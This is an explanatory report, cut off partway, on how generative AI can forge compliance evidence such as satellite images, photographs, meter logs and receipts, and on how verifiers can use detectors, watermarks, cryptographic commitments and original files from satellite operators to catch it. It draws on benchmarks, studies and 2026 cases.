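# Can generative models forge the evidence used to verify compliance?

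## What counts as evidence of compliance, and what forging it means

Verifying compliance means finding out whether a state, company or other operator has kept a rule that binds it. Nuclear inspectors do this for uranium and plutonium, environmental agencies for emissions, and auditors for accounts and safety tests. They see little of the regulated activity directly, so they rely on photographs, meter readings, logs and test results, many of which the inspected party supplies. Generative models, AI systems that produce images, text and data on request, have made such material easy to imitate convincingly.

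In a hypothetical case, an oil company has just fractured a new well in the United States. Gas comes up with the returning fluid, and federal methane rules require the company to account for what it captured, burned or vented. It sends the regulator a photograph of the site, a flow meter log and a performance test report. All three kinds of evidence appear in the real regulation, eCFR's *What are my notification, reporting, and recordkeeping requirements*, though for different pieces of equipment. For a well completion, the operator may send a list of its wells with one digital photograph of each, instead of up to fourteen records that include the hours of venting and the reasons for it. For certain compressors, it keeps the flow meter and calibration records itself. A company official certifies that the whole report is true, accurate and complete.

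The company here is the inspected party, whose compliance is in question and who may have a motive to deceive. The regulator is the verifier, who must decide whether the company kept the rule. Each item the company sends is an exhibit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which works out checks for treaties on large-scale AI development, calls these two roles the Prover and the Verifier. The Prover declares what it is doing, the Verifier checks the declaration, and enforcement may follow.

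To conclude from the photograph that the company captured its gas, the regulator has to believe that the picture shows this well, that someone took it on the stated day, that nobody has edited it, and that the separator in it (the vessel that splits gas from liquid) was connected and running. A cheat needs to make only one of these beliefs false. *The technology of verification*, a chapter on arms control from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts deception as a standing component of any monitoring system, alongside the instrument, its target, the data processing and the limits of accuracy. Its examples, from the 1980s, already include falsified records.

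### Four ways to deceive

*Fabrication* is inventing an exhibit. For example, a company that never brought a separator to the well has a model generate a picture of one there. Mondaq's *Altered States Of Evidence* describes a California case, Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, in which stiff faces and odd speech rhythms in the plaintiffs' videos made the court suspicious. The court ordered the plaintiffs to hand over the metadata, the details of time and device that a camera stores with a picture, and the metadata did not match the pictures. The court found that AI had made at least two of the exhibits and dismissed the case. It made no finding on the other suspect exhibits because it lacked the time, money and expertise.

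*Alteration* changes a real exhibit, for example by pasting a separator into a genuine photograph of the site or turning a 7 into a 1 in the meter log. Food Ingredients First's *Food businesses and delivery platforms face rising threat from AI-fabricated claims* reports on customers who edit mould or raw meat into photos of their meals to claim refunds. Annabel Kyle of the consultancy Food Alert says a convincing food picture now takes a free account and 30 seconds, where it used to take a professional photographer. Kyle's firm advises restaurants on such complaints, and Kyle calls the fraud emerging rather than endemic, so this is better evidence of how easy alteration has become than of how common it is.

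*Replay* passes off an old or foreign exhibit as current. The company sends last year's photograph, or one of a neighbour's well.

*Staging* means arranging a real scene so that an authentic recording of it misleads. The company trucks in a separator, photographs it beside the well and drives it away without connecting it. Staging can also deceive nuclear inspectors. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022), which inspects civil nuclear sites, lists using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another facility during the inspection among the ways to conceal a theft of nuclear material.

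Generative models make fabrication and alteration much easier. They help less with replay, since copying a file already took almost no effort, but they can move the shadows or change the season in an old picture to fit the new date. Staging still requires trucks, equipment and people who may talk. A verifier who gets good at detecting fabricated and altered evidence should therefore expect a determined cheat to move towards staging.

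### Authentic is not the same as true

An exhibit is authentic if the stated source produced it at the stated time and place and nobody has altered it since. Archivists use the word in nearly the same sense. The definitions in InterPARES Trust's *authenticity*, an entry in a dictionary for records managers, require a record to be genuine and free from tampering, but not to be accurate. Lawyers use the term more loosely. InterPARES Trust's *authentication* quotes a law dictionary that defines authenticating a thing as proving it "true or genuine", which does not clearly separate truth from genuineness.

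A photograph can be authentic and still mislead. In September 2026, while announcing new rules against misleading rental advertisements, the government of New South Wales cited a Sydney listing as an example of an AI-doctored picture. The flat's window appeared to look out on Bondi Beach, which is more than seven miles away. *This Bizarre Real Estate Photo Got Caught Up in Australia’s AI Image* (PetaPixel, 2026) reports the agency's reply that the photograph was real and the beach was a mural on the courtyard wall, for which the landlord had paid about $5,000. A hurried tenant could still have believed that the flat had a sea view.

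The same gap exists in technical systems. In *Spent Fuel NDA Project*, a Sandia National Laboratories study of instruments that measure spent nuclear fuel, Baldwin (2014) imagines sealed electronics that sign every reading while the detector and its cable lie outside the seal. If someone unplugs the detector and connects a signal generator, every signature remains valid. "Digitally-signed garbage is still garbage," Baldwin writes. An earlier Sandia paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, had announced a complete technical solution for two parties who expect each other to lie, but it assumed that they could deceive only by forging, modifying or retransmitting data. That assumption covers fabrication, alteration and replay but leaves out staging, which happens before there are any data to protect.

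An exhibit can also be forged but accurate. Suppose an operator captures every cubic foot of gas from a well, loses the photograph, and submits a replacement generated by a model. The regulator may well punish the operator for the forgery, but the forgery does not show that gas escaped.

### Who holds the instrument

How far a verifier can trust an exhibit depends largely on who controlled the camera or meter that produced it. If the inspected party did, it could have interfered at any point from recording to submission. Regulators often accept this risk because they cannot send an inspector to every well. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Technology Options for Collecting Compliance Monitoring Information* (2023) lists pre-approved smartphone apps and other tools that oil and gas operators can use to record the date, time and coordinates of their own inspections. These records reveal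 when an employee has filled in the form from the office. They are less effective against an operator who sets out to deceive, because the phone's owner may be able to change its clock or reported location.

At the other extreme, the verifier brings the instrument and takes it home afterward. According to Baldwin, an inspector who always keeps custody of the instrument and its data, and seals the instrument when it is idle, has no further worry about authenticating the data. Staging is still possible. The verifier's own satellite also belongs in this class, but if the verifier buys a satellite image from a company, the image's provenance (its documented history between the instrument and the verifier) is again in question.

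*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by a similar test. Some, such as satellite imagery and customs data, need little or nothing from the suspected state. Inspections need its permission, and reporting by the chips themselves needs prior agreement on how manufacturers build them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that physical inspection of data centers can often replace technical checks that nobody can yet carry out.

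Evidence can also come from an independent third party, a laboratory or an auditor with no stake in the result. Its independence depends on who chooses it and who pays it, and the size of that effect can be measured.

### What an exhibit is worth

Suppose the photograph arrives and looks right. How much should it move the regulator? That depends on how much likelier a compliant company was to produce it than a cheating one:

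worth of the exhibit = (chance that a compliant party would produce it) ÷ (chance that a cheating party could produce it too)

In a hypothetical example, a compliant company sends an acceptable photograph 95 times in 100, failing occasionally because, for instance, a camera breaks. If forgery is hard and a cheating company sends an acceptable photograph 10 times in 100, the photograph's worth as evidence is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. If forgery is easy and the cheating company succeeds 80 times in 100, that worth drops to 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. At 1, the photograph would carry no information about compliance.

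The verifier multiplies its prior odds by this ratio. If a regulator starts at 4 to 1 that the company complied (80 percent), the strong photograph raises the odds to 38 to 1 (97 percent), while the weak one raises them only to 4.75 to 1 (83 percent). Even when forgery is easy, a missing photograph is evidence of cheating, because 5 in 100 compliant companies fail to send one, compared with 20 in 100 cheating companies. A missing photograph therefore lowers the regulator's odds from 4 to 1 to even.

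This photograph can lose its value as evidence even if nobody forges it. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* says that if viewers cannot tell fakes by eye, all video may become less informative, including authentic footage. The philosophical paper *Real Fakes* adds that fakes can take away a person's grounds for a belief even when the belief is true. The honest operator is therefore left with an authentic photograph that proves little.

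Data from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat allow a rough estimate of how strongly a clean audit report indicated compliance. Highly polluting plants there had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had independent technicians repeat the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. For airborne particulates, the auditors reported 93 percent of plants under the legal limit, but 59 percent were over it in the repeat readings. If every plant under the limit got a clean report, then so did about 88 percent of the plants over it, and a compliant plant was only about 1.1 times as likely to get one as a violating plant. Generative models played no part in these audits. The price of an audit was often below the cost of taking the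 measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

For half of the 473 plants in the study, the experimenters then changed the auditors' terms. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a common pool, rechecked a random sample of their readings and, in the second year, tied their pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. The worth of a clean report rises from about 1.5 to about 8 across all pollutants, assuming that 44 readings in 100 exceeded the limit in both groups. The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show which of them reduced false reports, but none of them was a better way to detect a forged report from its contents.

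### False alarms and misses

The false alarm rate is the share of genuine exhibits, or of permitted activity, that the verifier wrongly flags. If it rejects 5 of 100 honest photographs, the rate is 5 percent. The miss rate is the share of forgeries, or of violations, that pass. If it accepts 10 of 100 forged photographs, the rate is 10 percent. When every cheating party submits a forgery, the worth of an accepted exhibit is one minus the false alarm rate, divided by the miss rate. With these figures, that is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, as before. A stricter verifier has a lower miss rate but a higher false alarm rate, as in the case of the landlord with the mural. In its material accounting, the IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability low, for example at 1 percent, because inspectors have to investigate every alarm.

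The agency also chooses its miss rate in advance when it decides how many items to check. Its basic formula is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items in store, D is the number a cheat would have to tamper with to divert a significant amount, and β is the accepted chance of picking none of them. With 200 items, 10 of them tampered with, and β at 10 percent, inspectors check 42. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every tampered item they pick. If forgery improved until they recognised only one in five, the same 42 checks would catch the cheat about 35 percent of the time, and inspectors would have to check all 200 items to get back to roughly 90 percent.

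### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Several defences in later sections rely on a few ideas from cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. If the operator changes a single 71 to 11 in a year of meter readings, the log no longer matches the hash the regulator has on file. But a hash does not show who computed it, and an operator who edits the log before anyone else has a copy of the hash can compute a new one.

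A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. In Baldwin's description, the instrument computes a hash of its message, encrypts the hash with the key and attaches the result as a tag. The recipient computes the hash again, decrypts the tag and compares the two. In public-key systems, the checking key differs from the signing key, so a regulator and a treaty partner can both check that the meter signed "14 March, 09:00, 71" without being able to sign it themselves. The date and time let them detect a reused reading. Without a part that changes every time, the operator could store one good signed reading and resend it, with a valid signature, whenever it needed one.

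A commitment is a hash handed over early, so that nobody can change the data behind it later without being discovered. For example, an operator gives the regulator the hash of its March log on 1 April, then hands over the log itself in June. (If the secret is a single meter reading, the operator has to add a random string before hashing, or the regulator could hash every possible reading until one matched.) Nuclear safeguards follow the same order without hashes. The inspectorate requires the operator's declaration before sharing its own measurement, so the operator cannot adjust the declaration to match. An operator can still invent the whole March log on 31 March, before committing to it, but the invented log then has to agree with measurements the operator has not seen.

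## Judging an image from the picture itself

Hashes, signatures and commitments help only if someone applied them before the picture reached the verifier. Often nobody did, and the verifier has only the picture to examine, such as a satellite image of a reactor site from a treaty partner or a photograph of a separator emailed by an oil company. The verifier can inspect the picture by eye or run it through a detector, which is software that sorts images into real and generated. Both methods are usually more accurate than guessing, but how much more depends on how the forger made the picture and, for software, on whether the detector was trained on that kind of picture.

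### How a model makes or edits a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann, 2024) describes how they are trained. Software adds random noise to real pictures a little at a time, and a neural network learns to remove it step by step. To make a new picture without a camera, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description such as "a nuclear power plant in winter, seen from above".

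The same kind of model can also change part of a real picture, which is called inpainting. The user marks a region and describes what should be there, and the model fills it in to match its surroundings. Some tools paste the new patch back into the original, leaving every other pixel unchanged. Others return the model's version of the whole frame, so even the unmarked part is only a close copy of the original. Two older techniques need no model. Splicing pastes in a piece of another picture, and copy-move duplicates a piece of the same one.

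Suppose a state wants to hide a new building at a known site. If it generates the whole image, the model has to get the coastline, the access road and the forty other buildings right, and the verifier can compare the result with any older image of the site. If it edits a real image, only the patch where the building stands is false, and that patch can be tiny. At half a metre per pixel, a building of 20 by 30 metres covers 2,400 pixels, or about a quarter of one percent of a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image.

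Software also has difficulty with partly edited pictures, because detectors trained on wholly generated pictures rely on traces that run through the entire frame. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested such detectors on edited pictures and found that those trained on many different generators still worked in part. They reliably caught medium and large edits, as well as edits for which the model had redrawn the whole frame. Small pasted patches were not among the edits they caught reliably.

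### What people can see

The early tests used lay people. Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*, chose nuclear power plants as a hard case for a generator because only about 400 exist. They collected 202 real images of 185 plants and used them to adapt Stable Diffusion 1.5, a freely available model. They generated 500 images with each of six variants of the model, some adapted and some not. In an online study, 447 people gave 16,125 ratings of how realistic the images looked, from 1 to 5. The real images averaged 3.75, and the best variant's images averaged 3.50.

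That is a small gap, but the raters were scoring realism, not deciding whether each image was genuine. In the study by Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann, only four untrained viewers made that decision, for 836 aerial pictures of various kinds of land. They accepted as real 75 percent of the real pictures and 57 percent of those from the best generator. By the measure used earlier, such a viewer's acceptance of a picture is worth 0.75/0.57, or about 1.3, as evidence that it is real.

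The 2024 generators gave users too little control over the image. Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues showed raters four images at a time from one variant and asked whether they depicted the same plant, from 1 (four different plants) to 5 (identical). The best variant scored 2.9. Giving the model a drawing of the site's layout mostly improved consistency a little, but it reduced realism ratings to between 2.3 and 3.0. Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery*, gained more control by building a fictional plant as a three-dimensional model in video game software. They could then view it from any angle, at any hour, with any number of cars in the parking lot, and have a generator make the view look like a photograph. They wanted the pictures for a tabletop exercise in treaty monitoring. On close inspection, the streets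 were too simple, some structures were lopsided and the shadows were not always consistent. A verifier in 2024 could therefore have made a forger's work much harder by asking for images of the same site from three directions.

Those results describe a model from 2022, and later tests are less reassuring. *HuiYanEarth-SAR* (2026) introduces a generator of radar satellite images, which are important for monitoring because radar works at night and through cloud. In a double-blind test, even the experts misjudged about 35 percent of the images, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The developers were testing their own product and had an incentive to show it at its best, but a forger would also have an incentive to use its most convincing images.

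*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of professionals. In 2024, 32 US government intelligence analysts tried to tell real photographs from generated ones, before and after a 30-minute lesson on the flaws of generated images. They had unlimited time and could zoom in. Before the lesson they were right 72 percent of the time, no better than the roughly 75 percent that members of the public had scored on the larger collection the pictures came from. The analysts did worst on the real photographs, calling about a third of them fake.

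The results table in Kamali and colleagues' study supports a gain of 5 or 6 percentage points from the lesson, which takes the analysts' accuracy from about 70 percent to about 75 or 76. Half the analysts saw picture set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. Those who began with set A gained 1 point and those who began with set B gained 10, for an average of 5 or 6. Kamali and colleagues report an effect of 9 points and a final accuracy of about 82 percent, but the 9 points are the difference between the two groups' gains. Since everybody took the lesson, its effect largely cancels out of that difference, which mostly reflects set A being easier. They also credit most of the improvement to better recognition of real photographs, but most of it came from recognizing more generated pictures. After the lesson, the analysts still called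 about a third of the real photographs fake.

These were also photographs of people. The lesson covered hands, teeth, waxy skin, garbled lettering and impossible shadows, only some of which have counterparts in satellite images. An imagery analyst who knows one reactor site well may do far better than these figures suggest, but would be relying on knowledge of the site as well as the picture.

### Two cases from 2026

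In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X. They supposedly showed American radar equipment at a base in Qatar before and after it was completely destroyed. According to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, researchers found that the "after" picture was an AI-altered version of a 2025 Google Earth image of a different American base, in Bahrain. A row of cars stood in exactly the same positions in the original and the altered version. By then the post had drawn millions of views.

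The forgery combined replay with alteration, since the damage was added to an image of the wrong country from the wrong year. The cars in the picture looked normal, and they exposed the forgery only because researchers found the original image and compared the two. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that genuine satellite images later showed damage to the base in Bahrain, though not the damage in the forged picture, so exposing a forgery does not tell a verifier what happened at the site.

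Whoever made that picture had to combine a map service with an image generator. On 30 July 2026, Google made that combination available to everyone using Google Earth on the web. *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) announced that users could zoom in on a place, tap "create image" and type what they wanted to see. Google's image model, Nano Banana 2, would then draw it using real satellite, aerial and three-dimensional imagery of that place. Horowitz, the product manager, suggested reconstructing Pompeii or putting a cabin on an empty lakeside lot.

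NPR's reporters easily made images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the United States Capitol flooded with Google's satellite image editor. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked the tool for a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, among other scenes, and told NPR that it rejected none of his requests. For Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), a reporter made images of missile sites in Iran and a cratered American air base for free, with a few words each. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda, who tracks nuclear arsenals, published a picture of two Russian missile silos, one real and one that the tool had added beside it, and invited readers to guess which was which. On 31 July Google withdrew the feature while it worked on stronger safeguards. In a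 statement that Android Authority reprinted, the company acknowledged that people "uniquely trust Google Earth."

None of these demonstrations measured how many viewers the pictures would fool, so they are weaker evidence than the rating studies on that point, but they are better evidence of how much effort a fake takes. In 2024 a research team had to adapt a model to nuclear plants and still could not keep a site's layout consistent. Two years later a member of the public could produce a picture from the true layout by typing a sentence. Google's withdrawal removed one convenient method, but the Tehran Times picture had appeared four months before that method became available.

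### What detectors can do

Software may detect statistical traces that people would not notice, and its reported accuracy is often high. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) reports 95 percent accuracy for a detector trained on two older collections of satellite images, DM-AER and FSI. But the test images came from the same two collections. A detector can do well on such a test by learning features specific to the collections' generators, or even to their real images, without learning much about forgeries in general.

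In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States describe a benchmark they built to separate these possibilities. It contains 18,410 overhead images. The 8,500 real ones come from six existing collections, with different satellites, aircraft, file formats and landscapes. Eight generators made another 7,500 from scratch, and the team edited real pictures to make the remaining 2,410. They tested five detectors, each trained on the same 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images.

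Each detector then went through three tests. The first used new images from the collections and generators in its training data. The second used real images from the same collections, but its generated images came from three new generators. The third and hardest used those three new generators and real images from three new collections. The counts in the dataset imply that the second and third tests share the same 1,000 generated images, so any difference between their results comes from the real images. The table gives the percentage of real images and of generated images that each detector classified correctly.

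| Detector | Familiar generators, familiar real images | New generators, familiar real images | New generators, new real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99 real / 99 generated | 98 / 79 | 82 / 79 |
| DINOv3-sup | 99 / 99 | 97 / 72 | 93 / 72 |
| Co-SPY | 90 / 100 | 89 / 83 | 54 / 83 |
| SimLBR | 93 / 95 | 92 / 78 | 79 / 78 |
| UnivFD | 55 / 75 | 55 / 72 | 68 / 72 |

The detectors AIDE and DINOv3-sup misclassify 1 percent of familiar images. On forgeries from new generators, they miss 21 and 28 percent respectively. When the real images are also unfamiliar, AIDE misclassifies 18 percent of them as fake, and Co-SPY misclassifies 46 percent. Co-SPY catches the most new forgeries, but its false positives would make it close to useless on unfamiliar images for a verifier that has to treat honest parties fairly.

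Detection rates also varied widely between generators. AIDE caught 97 percent of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.5, a general-purpose model, made from text. It caught only 52 percent of those from RSPaint, a model for editing overhead images, and DINOv3-sup caught 30 percent. Among the familiar generators, most of the hardest pictures came from NeDS, which simulates disaster damage in a given scene. RSPaint and NeDS both redraw the full frame, but they follow an edit instruction, and Arndt and colleagues judge the results highly realistic. The detectors are therefore weakest on realistic edits of existing scenes, which a cheat has the most reason to make.

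Among the real images, detectors performed worst on those from OrbitalNet, a collection for mapping buildings. AIDE flagged 100 of its 333 images as fake, and Co-SPY flagged 272. Detectors had the most difficulty with images that had cloud cover, low contrast, or bare land without buildings or trees, and very little with sharp images full of boats, vehicles and sports courts. This is a problem for treaty monitoring, which may well involve checking whether something has appeared in empty desert. Arndt and colleagues tried raising the contrast of the OrbitalNet images first. This cut AIDE's false alarms from 100 to 81 and SimLBR's from 87 to 63, but raised DINOv3-sup's from 40 to 44, so a verifier cannot rely on it for every detector.

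Ready-made detectors are likely to do worse. The team also tested versions of AIDE trained on general image collections instead of overhead ones, and these recognised between 42 and 61 percent of the real images on the hardest test. Detectors trained on the older satellite collections also did poorly on unfamiliar images. After training on DM-AER, AIDE scored 100 percent on that collection but 54 percent on the Oak Ridge images, where guessing scores 50. DM-AER supplied most of the pictures behind Yerzhanuly's 95 percent result.

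More data did not solve the problem. Detectors trained on RSFAKE-1M, a collection of a million images, averaged 63 percent on the other datasets. Those trained on the Oak Ridge set, which has about 2 percent as many images but far more variety, averaged 71 percent.

### Finding the edited part

If a picture is mostly genuine, the verifier wants to know which part is not. Some software is designed to mark the altered pixels. Researchers usually score it by F1, which combines precision (P), the share of marked pixels that were altered, and recall (R), the share of altered pixels that the software marked.

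F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A perfect map has an F1 of 1. If both shares are 27 percent, F1 is 0.27. The test requires edited pictures with a record of exactly which pixels changed, and such pictures are scarce. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026), a forerunner of the Oak Ridge benchmark, notes that wholly generated images can't be used because they contain no boundary to find. Its dataset has 30 carefully edited images and 30 authentic ones.

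Arndt and colleagues used the larger benchmark to check whether the skill carries over to other images. They trained a program called TruFor on FLDCF, an older set of edited overhead images, and it scored 0.951 on held-back images from that set but only 0.266 on the Oak Ridge images. FLDCF's edits cover randomly chosen areas and were made by software designed to restore what had been there, whereas many of the Oak Ridge edits add or move a recognisable object such as an aircraft or a road. TruFor had evidently learned what FLDCF's edits look like. The version its developers distribute, which was not trained on either team's overhead images, scored much higher on the Oak Ridge images, at 0.620.

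After training on the Oak Ridge images, TruFor scored 0.795 on them but only 0.411 on FLDCF. Its score was highest, 0.890, for patches that a diffusion model had filled in and the team had pasted back. It was lowest, 0.641, for objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture, presumably because the copied pixels come from the same camera on the same day. TruFor's training had included all the methods used to make these edits, and a single model generated all the filled-in patches. The benchmark doesn't test unfamiliar editing tools, so 0.795 is closer to a best case than to what a verifier should expect.

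Arndt and colleagues found that the size of an edit alone did not explain how well TruFor located it, and that the editing method and the image's content probably mattered more. This need not contradict Pandolfini and colleagues, who studied whether a detector can identify a picture as edited at all, rather than how well it locates the edit.

### Why most flagged images can be genuine

A detector that recognises 98 percent of real images sounds safe to rely on. Whether it is depends on how many forgeries the verifier receives. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 satellite images arrive in a year and that 10 are forgeries. The verifier runs AIDE, the forgers used generators that AIDE has not met, and the real images come from familiar sources. At the benchmark's rates:

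- of the 10 forgeries, AIDE flags 79 percent, or about 8;
- of the 990 genuine images, it flags 2 percent, or about 20.

So 28 images carry a flag, and about 20 of them are genuine. A verifier that treated every flag as proof of forgery would accuse honest parties more than twice as often as dishonest ones.

If the real images come from unfamiliar sources, for instance because a new satellite company has won the contract, AIDE still flags about 8 forgeries, but it also flags 18 percent of the genuine images, or about 178. Someone has to look into all 186 flagged images, and only one in 23 is a forgery.

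A flag from the same detector is more likely to be right when the verifier already has good reason to doubt the picture. If the odds that the picture is fake are even before the test, a flag raises them to 0.79/0.18, or about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 81 percent. That is enough to justify asking the inspected party for the original file or buying an image of the same place from another provider, but not enough to justify a finding of fraud.

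Passing the detector is only weak evidence that an image is real. With unfamiliar real images, a pass is worth 0.82/0.21, or about 3.9, by the measure used earlier. That figure averages over the three new generators, but a cheat could choose to use only RSPaint. AIDE misses 48 percent of RSPaint's images, which reduces the value of a pass to 0.82/0.48, or about 1.7.

Before relying on a detector, a verifier can estimate its false alarm rate by running it on a few hundred images known to be genuine and counting how many it flags. These images should come from the same satellite and show the same kind of terrain as those the detector will judge. The miss rate is harder to estimate this way because the verifier does not know which generator a future forger will use.

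### What a generator's watermark can show

Some generators mark the images they make. Google's mark, SynthID, is a pattern in the image that people cannot see but Google's software can detect. According to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*, Google designed it to survive screenshots and compression. Anyone can ask the Gemini app whether an image carries the mark. PetaPixel's *Google Rolls Out Pro AI Image Features for Everyone* (2026) quotes Google as saying people had done so over 20 million times between November 2025 and early March 2026.

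Finding SynthID in a picture is strong evidence that the image, or at least that version of it, came from a Google model, because cameras do not add the mark. In the same month as the Tehran Times case, another image supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft on the ground in Iran. The news agency AFP found SynthID in the image, which also contained gibberish coordinates, according to its report carried by The Straits Times.

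The mark does not identify who used the model or establish that the scene is false. A site manager may have asked the model to brighten a dark photograph of a separator that really was running. The regulator is still right to refuse the picture and ask for the original.

A verifier learns nothing from the absence of the mark. Genuine photographs lack it, but so do pictures from generators that do not apply it, pictures edited by hand, and old images passed off as new. None of the eight generators in the Oak Ridge benchmark is Google's. A genuine image lacks the mark essentially 100 times in 100, and so does a forgery by anyone who knows about the mark and chooses another tool, which makes the ratio 1 for such forgeries. A verifier should therefore never record "no watermark found" as a point in the picture's favour.

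Google nonetheless offered the SynthID mark as its main reassurance about the Google Earth feature, saying that anyone unsure about an image could ask Gemini or use Lens, its visual search tool. Korda answers that researchers quickly disproved this, and that casual viewers won't bother to check anyway. The second objection hardly applies to inspectors, who are paid to check. They can make the SynthID test a routine step, since it is quick and will catch careless forgers.

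### Photographs from the ground, and receipts

Most compliance pictures come from phones. There is much more evidence about how well people judge everyday images, and it is discouraging. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62 percent of the time. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult cases, and 165 people scored 54 percent. They spent about seven seconds on each picture, so a patient examiner might do better, although the analysts with unlimited time reached only 72 percent. If viewers are equally accurate on real and generated pictures, those who are right 62 percent of the time are about 1.6 times as likely to accept a real picture as a generated one. At 54 percent accuracy, the ratio is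 about 1.2.

Detectors for ground photographs have a particular weakness when used for compliance work. As anlen and Wojciak (2026) argue in *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments*, most of them were developed to catch face-swapping, and they look for odd skin, blinking and lighting on faces. In June 2025 the organisation WITNESS, which runs a service that sends suspicious footage to forensic teams, examined a video of the bombing of Evin prison in Tehran. Several teams reported that their most advanced tools relied on there being people in the picture. Teams gave the same caveat for footage of an explosion in Iran and of protests in Georgia. Real footage with artificial smoke or explosions added was even harder to assess. A photograph of a separator, a smokestack or a waste pond has no face in it, so a regulator should ask the vendor for test results on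 industrial scenes before buying a detector.

Detectors built for one kind of scene may do better than general ones. Anlen and Wojciak cite research at the University of California, Berkeley, where strong general detectors struggled to tell real explosion videos from generated ones, while a detector trained only on explosions and combined with a model of their physics did much better. They doubt that anyone can build such a detector for every kind of scene, but a regulator doesn't need that. An agency that receives thousands of photographs of the same few types of equipment already has the genuine images for a training set and would only need to add generated ones.

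A forged photograph has already disrupted a safety inspection regime. After a minor earthquake in the north-west of England in December 2025, a generated picture spread online showing severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains until it could have the bridge inspected. Kamali and colleagues and anlen and Wojciak both report that 32 services were affected. Stopping the trains was sensible because nobody could judge the picture on the spot, and a delay is far less harmful than a train on a broken bridge. Network Rail did not need a detector because it could check the bridge itself.

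Refund desks and insurers have more pictures to check and less time for each. The diners who add mould to a photograph of their own meal are editing a real scene, as is a motorist who adds a dent to a picture of their own car. The crockery or number plate is correct, and the background is familiar. As with satellite images, the false part may be too small for a detector to find and too plausible for a clerk to question.

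A receipt offers even less to examine. It is a few lines of print on plain paper, with no terrain and few shadows for a forger to get wrong, and an employer typically sees only a phone picture of it. An expense clerk would do better to check the payment records in the restaurant's till and at the employee's bank than to study the creases, because editing a picture cannot create those records for a dinner that never took place.

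## Authenticating an image from outside the picture

A false satellite image can conflict with records that the forger does not control. The operator keeps a catalogue of the satellite's images, public trackers record the satellite's position, and other satellites photograph the same ground before and after, and sometimes on the same day. Checking these records takes longer than running a detector, but the result depends much less on how convincing the forgery looks.

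### Getting the original file

A verifier who receives a satellite image should ask which satellite took it, then ask that satellite's operator for its own copy. According to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, established operators deliver images with metadata that list the sensor, time, exact location and everyone who handled the file between order and delivery. Comparing the two copies shows whether anyone altered the image after it left the operator and, if so, what they changed.

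On 28 February 2026, the Chinese start-up MizarVision posted a colour image of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base. It closely resembled an image that the American operator Vantor had released earlier that day, but Vantor's satellite records only in black and white. Stephen Wood of Vantor told SpaceNews that MizarVision had used an AI program to add the colour.

An inspector can check a satellite image against the original by emailing the operator and often must buy a copy, since leading operators forbid customers to resell what they buy. The check fails if the inspected party owns the operator and the operator refuses to cooperate. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Four days later the Russian defence ministry presented satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian Buk missile launchers near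 the flight path. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data* records that Russia gave investigators low-resolution copies but never the original image files. In March 2020 Russia replied that it had not kept the imagery of Zaroshchenske, the village from which it said Ukraine had fired. Russia would have had every reason to keep authentic images that cleared it of 298 deaths, so the missing originals are evidence against the images' authenticity.

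The seller's copy can also be false. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, recalls that the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen bought an aerial image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands in 2013 and found that someone had replaced a weapons storage area with trees, fields and invented roads. Middlemen add another risk. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Der Spiegel removed several photographs from its Iran coverage because AI had very likely made them. The photographs had passed from one agency through another into German image databases. A verifier should therefore buy directly from the operator and compare the image with other sources.

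### Checking the orbit

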